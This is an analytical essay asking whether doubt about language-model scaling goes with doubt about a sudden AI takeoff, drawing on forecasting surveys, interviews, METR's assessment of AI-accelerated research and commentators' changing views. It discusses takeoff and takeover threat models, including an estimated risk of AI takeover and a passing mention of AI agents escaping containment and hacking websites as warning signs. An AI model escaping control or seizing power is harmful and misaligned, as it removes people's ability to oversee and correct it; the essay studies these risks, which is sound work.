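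The superforecasters had other reasons to doubt that the world would change quickly. Participants forecast four extreme events, including a halving of global energy use within a year. The experts gave each event a median probability above 18%, and the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and to people stepping in, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

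This is the only study here that changes one belief hypothetically and measures the effect on another. It suggests that doubt about AI's abilities can lead to doubt about a rapid rise in capability but has little to do with doubt about rapid social change. A sample of eighteen people is too small to establish this, and METR calls the results only suggestive. A threefold acceleration is also far slower than a sudden takeoff, and doubting that AI will soon do a month of research isn't the same as doubting language models.

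The institute's largest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gathers forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This happened in the panel's second year, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Williams reported. Panelists with low forecasts for AI in mathematics had often argued that the language-model paradigm couldn't do such work, and several had called for entirely new architectures.

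In late 2025 the institute designed a round of questions around the idea that AI could speed up its own development. The questions it reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* are indirect and cover a coding benchmark, hiring of junior staff, company valuations and data centers. The median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on a recent set of those problems shortly after the survey closed. The experts therefore look too cautious about capability, but someone could expect slow progress up to AGI and very fast progress afterward.

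An earlier LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but these concern how capable AI becomes by that year, not how quickly it improves after AGI. The institute's post *Introducing LEAP* gave 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. As the blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, these aren't simple probabilities, because panelists had forecast how the panel would later judge what happened. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid should have answered 20% for rapid. The institute corrected its wording.

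*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050. The same round asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040 and when a "rapid AI progress" scenario might occur. The answers would allow a comparison between panelists who named the limits of current methods as an obstacle and those who didn't, but the institute's summary doesn't include one.

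### Interviews that cover both doubts

Field returned to the subject in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, the three interviewed 25 people, including 11 current or former researchers at leading AI companies and nine academics. They asked whether there was a clear path to AI that can do AI research, and what would happen once it existed.

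Both answers varied with where people worked, and the two doubts appeared together at the level of groups. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, and they were also more skeptical of explosive growth.

We can't tell whether the two doubts go together in individuals, because Field and colleagues don't report how many of the people who saw major obstacles also doubted explosive growth. Some participants didn't fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and visible.

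The two questions also overlap, because recursive self-improvement needs AI that can do AI research, and this overlap alone would link people's answers. Some of the skeptics said that AI would need fundamental breakthroughs before it could keep improving without people. They inferred one doubt from the other, so no deeper premise or alliance is needed to explain why they held both.

Other remarks fit the alliance and selection explanations better. One PhD student said an academic who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said people in academia avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. Company researchers also said strong believers tend to leave universities for industry, while more skeptical participants said companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. These are the impressions of a small group who agreed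 to talk, out of 182 people invited, but they were describing their own workplaces.

The two doubts may also pair up differently in other countries. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degrees in Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. If both are true of Chinese researchers, many of them may expect AGI relatively early while doubting a sudden takeoff. But this is weak evidence, since it rests on one professor's impression and survey results for Asia as a whole.

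### A survey that would settle the matter

The table shows which doubt each study measured. None of them reports how the two are related in the same people.

| Study | Doubt about scaling | Doubt about a sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Field, 111 experts | Yes | No |
| AAAI, 475 respondents | Yes | Not in the 76% result |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 respondents in 2023 | No | Yes, about 300 people per question |
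| Adversarial collaboration, 22 participants | No | Only through the assumption that the world changes slowly |
| METR pilot, 18 forecasters | No, though it varied AI's research ability | Partly, through a threefold acceleration |
| LEAP, 339 experts | Only in some written explanations | Only indirectly |
| Field and colleagues, 25 interviews | Partly, as obstacles to automating AI research | Partly, as skepticism about explosive growth |

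A better survey would need three questions to measure the doubts. How likely is it that today's kind of model, with better training and more compute, will reach AGI? If it does, how likely is AI far beyond human ability within a year of that? If some other kind of AI reaches AGI first, how likely is the same jump within a year? Comparing the second and third answers would show whether a person's doubt about scaling gives them any reason to doubt a sudden takeoff. Researchers should vary the order of the questions, since people who have just expressed one doubt may try to sound consistent.

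To tell the explanations apart, the survey would also need questions about what might connect the doubts. One could be whether AI that improves at one kind of task usually improves at unrelated ones, a practical way of asking whether intelligence is a single quantity. Others could cover how much respondents trust AI companies, AI ethics researchers and AI-risk proponents, and whom they work with. The survey should include both a random sample of researchers and the critics journalists quote most, to show whether the two doubts are more strongly linked among well-known critics.

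The sample would have to be large but feasible. Suppose three-quarters of respondents doubt scaling, and 55% of those doubters also doubt a sudden takeoff, compared with 45% of other respondents. Researchers would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. They would need about twice as many to test for the difference separately among people who accept a suspected shared premise and people who reject that premise. AI Impacts has already recruited more people than that, but it asked each of them only some of its questions.

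A single survey still couldn't show which belief came first, so the researchers should question the same people again after major news. LEAP is well placed to do this. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who forecast AI's overall impact twice, nine months apart, 26% changed their answer by more than one level on a ten-level scale. That is only about 69 people, so LEAP would have to enlarge the panel or wait for several such changes. It could start with the panelists who wrote that language models couldn't do advanced mathematics. If Alpöge and Claude's proof changed their minds about language models, the institute could ask whether they now think a sudden takeoff is more likely too.

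## Who holds one doubt without the other, and who has changed their mind?

Several prominent people have held one of the two doubts without the other. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has doubted scaling while warning that the missing ideas could appear unexpectedly. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that takeoff would be gradual but expected AI to keep improving and to become dangerous. In November 2026, Patel, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, and Kapoor, Narayanan and a co-author made new statements, each with a different combination of views on scaling and takeoff.

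### A sudden takeoff from a new idea

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a single project to build an AI that would improve itself and quickly outpace the rest of the world. Part of his argument was that a human brain has much the same design as a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times as large, yet humans have been to the Moon. He concluded that a modest change in design can greatly increase what a mind can do. Evolved brains couldn't design their successors, but an AI that understood its own design could use each improvement to find another.

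Hanson replied that minds get their power more from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge than from a few deep ideas. No project would invent most of these alone, and rivals would copy and buy from each other, so progress would spread through the whole economy. But he didn't expect that progress to be slow. Farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster, and Hanson thought another such change could cut the time it takes the economy to double from about fifteen years to weeks or months. The two men disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

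Neither of them could have doubted today's language models, which didn't exist yet. But Yudkowsky expected the decisive step to be an insight into how intelligence works, and he criticized people who hoped to get intelligence out of neural networks without understanding it. He was the leading advocate for taking AI risk seriously in 2008, and he expected a sudden takeoff but had no faith in anything like scaling. Byrnes now holds a similar position.

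Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, made a similar distinction in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, including real understanding of language, learning that builds on earlier learning, and planning at many levels of detail. Without them, he argued, a faster computer would only reach the wrong answer sooner. But he refused to infer that AGI was far away, citing an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

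The story supports the view that the key idea could arrive suddenly, but it is weak evidence for a sudden takeoff. Szilard's idea needed another discovery, nuclear fission, before anyone could use it, and the first reactor didn't run until December 1942, nine years after he had the idea. If AI followed the same course, the insight would come without warning, but people would have plenty of warning before the machine was running.

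Russell is still a useful exception to the alliance explanation. Belief in scaling helps people who want the public to worry about AI soon, yet Russell doubted scaling and, like Marcus, signed the pause letter.

### A gradual takeoff without doubting progress

Christiano wrote the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

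Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something valuable, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. Because many groups are competing for large rewards, people will already be using the slightly worse AI by then, and it will be changing the economy. He also responded to the comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that evolution never selected apes for their ability to do science, so that ability could appear abruptly as a by-product. AI developers aim at useful abilities all along, and should therefore get them in smaller steps.

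Expecting a gradual takeoff doesn't require doubting scaling or feeling comfortable about risk. Christiano thought gradual change could still end in humans losing control. In a 2023 exchange with Byrnes, he said that progress in language models had raised his probability from 25% to 50% that scaled-up deep learning would soon transform the world. He continued to defend a gradual takeoff.

Paul Christiano now takes a much faster change seriously. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

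The timing matters a lot under Christiano's 2018 definition. World output has not grown at anything like 19% a year, the rate that would double it in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon doubled within a year, that doubling would come before any four-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast by his definition. His claim about capability could survive, because weaker systems did come first, but the expectation that they would transform the economy before stronger ones replaced them would have failed. Slow adoption could even make such a takeoff look more sudden, if superintelligence could get around the obstacles that had held weaker AI back.

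### How the beliefs of AI-risk proponents changed

AI-risk proponents also hold a set of related views. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three that many people in AI safety and the rationalist and effective altruist movements have "coalesced around". They expect that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterward.

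Their predecessors expected something different. The table compares the older scenario, as *Foom & Doom 1* describes it, with the one in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

| | Older scenario | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| **Who builds the AI** | A small team | A leading AI company |
| **Computing power** | Very little | Enormous data centers |
| **What it starts from** | A new system that looks unimpressive | Language models that can do all of a company's programming |
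| **Length of the takeoff** | Days, weeks or perhaps months | About a year |

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance now think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says most of them regard the older scenario as extremely unlikely or already disproved. So people who believed in a fast takeoff used to be indifferent to existing methods, but that belief now depends on those methods continuing to work.

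Allegiance could explain part of this. The argument for a fast takeoff changed while the conclusion that people should be very worried remained, so it is fair to suspect that something else was supporting that conclusion. But the people also changed. Many joined the field because language models impressed them, so the average view could shift without anyone changing their mind. The conclusion also changed somewhat, since a takeoff lasting a year is much slower than one lasting a few days, and many AI-risk proponents spent the years in between defending Christiano's gradual takeoff.

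Evidence explains the new mechanism better. Neural networks could do little in 2008, but by 2025 language models were writing useful software, which gave anyone a reason to expect something like them to automate AI research. The newer view is also coherent, because the people who hold it think language models are the fast route.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, offer a more direct test. The forecasters' most likely year for AGI was 2027, and their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which, if it continued, would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Publishing the shortfall suggests that they were not only defending a position, since one would then expect them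 to hide bad results.

Then their forecasts moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It cited new models and faster growth in the length of the tasks AI could do. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that almost nothing had changed.

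The largest shift came three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the largest single reason for the shift.

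### Does faster AI research mean a sudden takeoff?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

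The estimate is less certain than "doubling" suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and people in AI safety have more reason to do that than people who already distrust the field. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents split into factions when their trust differs in this way.

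Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a log scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Under their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They were right to distrust the model after that underestimate, but making it predict much faster progress wouldn't necessarily fix it.

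Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. One is that AI will soon automate AI research, which he now thinks much more likely. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, and on this he moves only moderately. He breaks the feedback loop into three stages:

1. A more capable model does more research work.
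2. More research work adds up to more total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back.
3. More effort produces a more capable model.

METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first stage but changed his view of the second only a little. A doubling from extra labor rules out the strictest claims that experiments are the bottleneck, but computing power could still run short later. He thinks the third stage looks slightly stronger than before.

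AI can speed up progress without causing an explosion, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each gain in capability leads, through the three stages, to a further gain r times as large. One gain from human researchers then becomes 1 + r + r² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. With r = 0.41, the total is 1.7, which matches the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Human effort then produces more progress, but the total stays finite. An explosion requires r to reach 1, so that each gain leads to another at least as large.

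The disagreement is therefore about whether r will keep rising. Lifland and colleagues also consider a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which corresponds to r = 0.17. A straight line from there through 0.41 in November reaches 1 in early 2028. Two uncertain points can't support a forecast, but they help explain why the same report worries some people far more than others. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which is some reason to think it might compound.

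The assessment bears on both doubts because the models doing this work are language models. If a critic revised both views after reading it, the revision wouldn't show that a shared stance had connected them, because both changes would be responses to the same evidence.

### Patel drops one doubt and keeps part of the other

Dwarkesh Patel has changed his mind the most. In 2023 he spoke of a slow takeoff already under way, and according to Limitless Podcast he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

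His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI has proved theorems without asking deep new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas an AI company wants a model that trains more cheaply or scores better, and it can measure both without new theory.

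He also cites METR's assessment and the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them to over $7,000 during one summer. The OpenAI figure measures spending, though, which can grow faster than what researchers learn.

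Patel still has a low opinion of current models as general workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they remain worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He still thinks they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. But he claims that a narrow system, if it specializes in the right area, can find what a general one needs. He expects such systems to make about six years' worth of progress in a single year, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

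This claim is demanding because, by Amdahl's law, a sixfold speed-up requires that no more than a sixth of the work stay at its old pace, even if AI does the rest instantly. Mathematics may be a misleading guide here, since a computer can check a proof with little computation, while some ideas in AI show their value only in a very large training run. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, adds that much of the work of building AGI is deciding what to measure. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as prediction error on unseen text or how quickly a system masters a new video game.

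Patel's reasons are specific enough for someone else to check, which makes it more likely that evidence changed his mind rather than allegiance. But he changed it during three months of debating the question, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay. We can't tell from Patel's own account whether Larsen supplied good arguments or whether spending time with him made ordinary arguments feel stronger.

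### Fast capability, slow institutions

Three days before Patel's essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want early warning of recursive self-improvement, and one of their four research questions is how to measure progress toward it. A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had written that the field was nowhere close to achieving it.

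Their central belief is still that people and organizations, more than capability, will set the pace of change in society. Their shift on self-improvement is also smaller than it may look, because someone can take a possibility seriously enough to test it and still think it unlikely. They say they take it seriously precisely because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of an explosion.

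The difference concerns open-ended work. AI has improved quickly on tasks where a computer can check the result, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and other tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

This conflicts less with METR's assessment than it seems, because METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. AI could be doubling a laboratory's pace and still write bad papers. Patel would add that the laboratory doesn't need the papers. He and Kapoor and colleagues disagree mainly about how much of AI research consists of tasks that someone can score. The best evidence would be an AI that improved a large model more than once in a way no person had specified.

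Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with some other critics of the industry. They object to people who treat existing jobs and institutions as fixed and want only to protect them, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They respond to the claim that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs by asking how to make the trials faster. Two critics who took their beliefs from their allies would have little reason to say this. But the new position suits an organization that presents itself as belonging to neither camp, and a text by three people may not show exactly what any one of them used to think.

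### A takeoff skeptic inside an AI company

Erdil combines the beliefs differently. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he and Kokotajlo discuss whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion. Patel summarizes Erdil's probability as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%, though Erdil himself said 10 to 20% over the next three years.

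Erdil doubts the feedback loop behind a software-only explosion. Such an explosion would have to make years of progress in months with a roughly fixed stock of chips and real data, and continue through many tenfold improvements before fizzling out. Erdil thinks the evidence is not yet good enough to give that high odds. Davidson changed his view only moderately on nearly the same question.

Erdil is bullish on capability. He expects AI by 2027 that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared in an episode that Patel called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Erdil now seems to expect powerful AI sooner than he did then, although the title isn't a forecast and AGI isn't the same as full automation. In the episode, they compared AI with the Industrial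 Revolution, which depended on changes in farming, law, finance and transport as well as on more horsepower. His current doubt about a software-only explosion fits that comparison, because he doubts that one input is enough on its own.

Erdil works for one of the companies whose promises many takeoff skeptics distrust, so hostility to AI developers is unlikely to explain his doubt about a sudden takeoff, though his job might give him other reasons to find one unlikely. He is also a skeptic only by the standards of this debate. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of machines becoming vastly better than people within two years of human-level AI. Erdil gives at least a 10% chance of an explosion within three years of today, and his estimate doesn't assume that human-level AI has already arrived.

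### What a skeptic said would change their mind

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) illustrates how to check a change of mind by recalling what he and skeptical colleagues would have said twenty years earlier. They thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would explode out of a hacker's basement without warning. They would have expected signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, or solving the most famous problems in mathematics, and would have said that was the time to panic.

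Both kinds of warning sign have now appeared. Strictly speaking, the skeptics' prediction came true, because there was no explosion without warning. But they had also said what such signs would mean, and Aaronson thinks they should stand by what they said. He scorns people who demand a new sign each time the last one they asked for appears. Still, signs that AI is dangerous don't necessarily show that takeoff will be fast, so someone could accept the danger, as Aaronson urges, and continue to expect a gradual takeoff.

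An advance commitment of this kind is more informative than a later account of why someone changed their mind, because people tend to remember their reasons as neater than they were. Very few people make such commitments. Marcus did when he offered to admit error over a hypothetical GPT-10, but nobody built that system.

The cases are also weak evidence of how common any of these combinations is. If 90% of people who doubt scaling also doubted a sudden takeoff, there would still be 100 exceptions among 1,000 scaling skeptics, and someone looking for exceptions could easily find many. Public figures are also an unrepresentative group, because audiences reward an interesting change of mind more than a dull one. Patel is one of the cases here, and he interviewed two of the others, Christiano and Erdil, within eleven days.

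## How much should a shared allegiance count against a view?

A shared allegiance is a good reason to give less weight to agreement among allies, and sometimes a reason for the allies themselves to be less confident. It is not evidence against an argument that a reader can check. Even if critics of AI held both doubts only because their friends do, both doubts could still be correct.

In a 1941 essay, the writer C. S. Lewis used the example of a bank balance to explain why a person's motives can't settle whether his view is correct. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check his sums rather than study his psychology. His wishes become relevant only if the sums are wrong, when they may help explain the mistake.

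The genetic fallacy is judging a claim only by where it came from. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for a common version, in which people assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he became so foolish. He named it after the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his mother dismiss his father's correct statement about triangles as something he said only because he was a man.

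A comment on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's view that a reason is a special kind of cause, and that Bulverists try to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons". People on several sides of the AI debate do this. Sacks attributed distrust of AI to a billion dollars from effective altruists, and Gebru and Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to eugenics. Even if both histories were accurate, we would know no more about how fast a takeoff would be.

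### What agreement among allies is worth

Most people can't check the technical arguments about scaling, so they look at how many experts are on each side. That number is informative only if the experts don't all make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If n people's errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent witnesses is

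n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between people's errors is 0.5, ten people's estimates count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent estimates, because averaging cancels out only the errors they don't share. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the error variance of a single estimate, but correlation raises that fraction to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of independent estimates is the reciprocal of this fraction.

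The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large the group. If r were only 0.1, the 475 respondents to the AAAI survey would count as about ten witnesses, and so would the 1,134 company employees who signed the 2026 open letter. This is a rough guide, because a signature isn't a numerical estimate, but it suggests that adding names to a list hardly matters after the first hundred or so.

We don't know r for predictions about AI. In other fields, experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff making forecasts for *Time* magazine, and values from 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sports. The usual explanation is that experts have similar training and see the same data. However, these are correlations between judgments. The correlations between errors may be lower,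 because judgments also agree when everyone is right.

Language models provide a closer example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of the same texts and found that they were worth only about two independent votes, which corresponds to r = 0.44 in the formula above. The models' errors were correlated even across families, and the errors of critics at different universities may be too.

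Suppose a reader starts out thinking that scaling is as likely to fail as to succeed, and that one critic's word would double the odds of failure. One critic would then raise her probability of failure to 67%. Ten independent critics would multiply the odds by 2^10 and raise it to 99.9%. Ten correlated critics who count as 1.8 independent ones would multiply the odds by about 3.5 and raise it to 78%. The correlation removes most of what the other nine critics add, but their agreement still doesn't count against the view. Treating an opponent's word as evidence for the opposite goes beyond this discount, and strong mistrust made Weatherall and O'Connor's simulated agents less accurate.

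Allegiance is only a rough sign of how correlated people's errors are. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a better test in *Experts* (2001), using the example of a guru with devoted followers. A follower's agreement adds no evidence if she would have agreed just as readily had the guru been wrong. If she agrees 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong, her agreement leaves the odds that the guru is right unchanged. If she agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right but only 40% when the guru is wrong, her agreement doubles those odds.

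In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle always holds. A follower who chose her guru carefully may be an exception, since her choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable.

By Goldman's test, agreement from an ally who looks for mistakes is stronger evidence than agreement from a stranger who reads the same blogs. Greenblatt, like Byrnes, works on AI safety, but he disputed much of Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff. He still gives an extreme version of such a takeoff a 3% chance, and that estimate is more informative than an admirer's endorsement would be because he challenged the case.

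The same questions apply to every camp.

| Group | What could push members toward the same error | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ethics researchers** | Co-authors from their own field and a common distrust of company data | Whether public models can do what the researchers said they could not |
| **Critics of deep learning** | Attention to the same failures, and careers spent on rival methods | Dated predictions about the limits of neural networks |
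| **AI-risk proponents** | The same forecasting models, funders and friends | Forecasts whose dates have passed |
| **Company staff** | The same internal data and a financial interest in the employer | Proofs, and tests of released models |

Financial interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-funded ones. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a reader should give less weight to a company's favorable findings than to its unfavorable ones.

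It is harder to say what counts as bad news for an AI company, since some critics think frightening predictions help sell its products. LeCun's case is clearer. His company is developing an alternative to language models, so his admission that they are very good at programming and mathematics is more convincing than his claim that they are a dead end.

### Should holding the whole package lower your confidence?

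The philosophers Michael Huemer and Hrishikesh Joshi think people who agree with their side about everything should be suspicious of their own beliefs. In a passage reprinted in *The clustering of political beliefs* (2008), Huemer calls two beliefs logically unrelated if neither would be evidence for or against the other. His example is that Americans who support gun control are much more likely to support welfare programs and abortion rights.

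Huemer argues, in a passage quoted on the page *political psychology*, that skill at finding the truth can't explain why people's views on many unrelated questions fall into two opposite clusters. People who are good at finding the truth would agree with each other, but people who are bad at it should be wrong in all sorts of ways, not gather around the opposite answer to every question. He concludes that neither the liberal nor the conservative cluster is likely to be the true one.

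Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, contrasts politics with a hard physics quiz. On the quiz, physicists would mostly give the same answers, while everyone else would guess. But if one political side is right about everything in dispute, the other must be "anti-reliable", meaning it does worse than guessing. That can happen when the questions are connected. For example, an engineer who thinks gravity on the Moon is 2.62 meters per second squared, instead of 1.62, will get many landing calculations wrong. But it is hard to think of a single mistake that would make someone wrong about abortion, the minimum wage and immigration.

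Joshi supports this with a survey in which 406 people answered nine political questions. Views on the minimum wage and on whether the police treat Black Americans unfairly, for instance, had a correlation of 0.44. A single left-right factor accounted for 44% of the variation in all nine answers. Joshi thinks it would be irrational for partisans to simply switch sides on a few questions, and recommends instead that they become less confident and look for the best evidence on the other side.

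The argument is weak when there are only two questions. Someone who guesses the answers to nine yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong, but a 1 in 4 chance with two. A critic who doubts both scaling and a sudden takeoff therefore doesn't need a strange theory to explain why others are wrong about both.

But many people in the AI debate hold a much larger set of views. A critic may also believe that chatbots are nearly useless, that extinction warnings are advertising and that companies exaggerate the threat to jobs. Someone worried about AI risk may believe that open models are dangerous, that current safety methods will fail and that governments should halt development. Joshi's argument should worry anyone who agrees with their camp on all these questions. It has less force against Russell, who took AI risk seriously while doubting scaling, or Bracy, who criticizes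 her own allies.

### What if the questions are connected?

Joshi accepts that the special problem disappears if one principle explains every disagreement. Econlib's *Holcombe, Sowell, and Tim Urban's Ladder* describes one such proposal, in which the economist Thomas Sowell traces political disagreements to two underlying "visions", constrained and unconstrained. Joshi doubts that a broad principle can explain this much, because most political questions also depend on disputed facts. Two people who care equally about the poor can disagree about the minimum wage if they disagree about its effect on jobs.

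The same distinction matters for AI. Distrust of corporate power is a value and can't settle whether scaling will work. The premise that intelligence is not a single quantity is a factual claim that bears on both scaling and takeoff, so a critic who relies on it can answer Joshi. AI-risk proponents can likewise connect their two beliefs through the premise that language models will automate AI research.

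A critic who uses one premise to connect the two doubts should be less confident that at least one of them is correct than if the doubts were independent. Suppose each doubt is 70% likely to be correct. If they are independent, there is a 9% chance that both are wrong. If both are correct exactly when the premise is true, that chance is 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something like this when they say that their worldview is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

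### What if one side is more reliable?

In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden argues that belonging to a cluster should make people more confident that they are right about everything. In his model, some people think for themselves and have a better than even chance of answering each question correctly. The rest copy all their answers from randomly chosen opinion leaders. The independent thinkers make scattered mistakes, so the fully correct set of answers is more common among them than any other set. The followers form other clusters around their leaders' mistakes. One side can therefore be right about everything without the other side being less reliable than chance.

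Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. A random person has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right, while someone at the center of one of two clusters has about a 50% chance. But the model also implies that this person's confidence should fall from 60% to about 50% on any question where the clusters disagree, unless other evidence shows which cluster is the independent one. So Hedden defends the partisan's set of views as a whole, but gives no support to confidence on the disputed questions.

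The model also requires independent thinkers to do better than a coin toss on every question. That is doubtful for AI, where even well-informed people may share a bias. The LEAP panel's experts, for example, underestimated progress in coding. If most independent thinkers lean the wrong way on a question, their views will cluster around the wrong answer.

A partisan could still have good reasons to trust one side. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people may believe their own side because they infer it is more likely to be right, rather than out of loyalty. But they need some basis for that inference besides their existing opinions. Joshi compares a partisan who lacks such a basis to a father who is sure his two-year-old is the cutest in the world and tells doubters to just look at the child.

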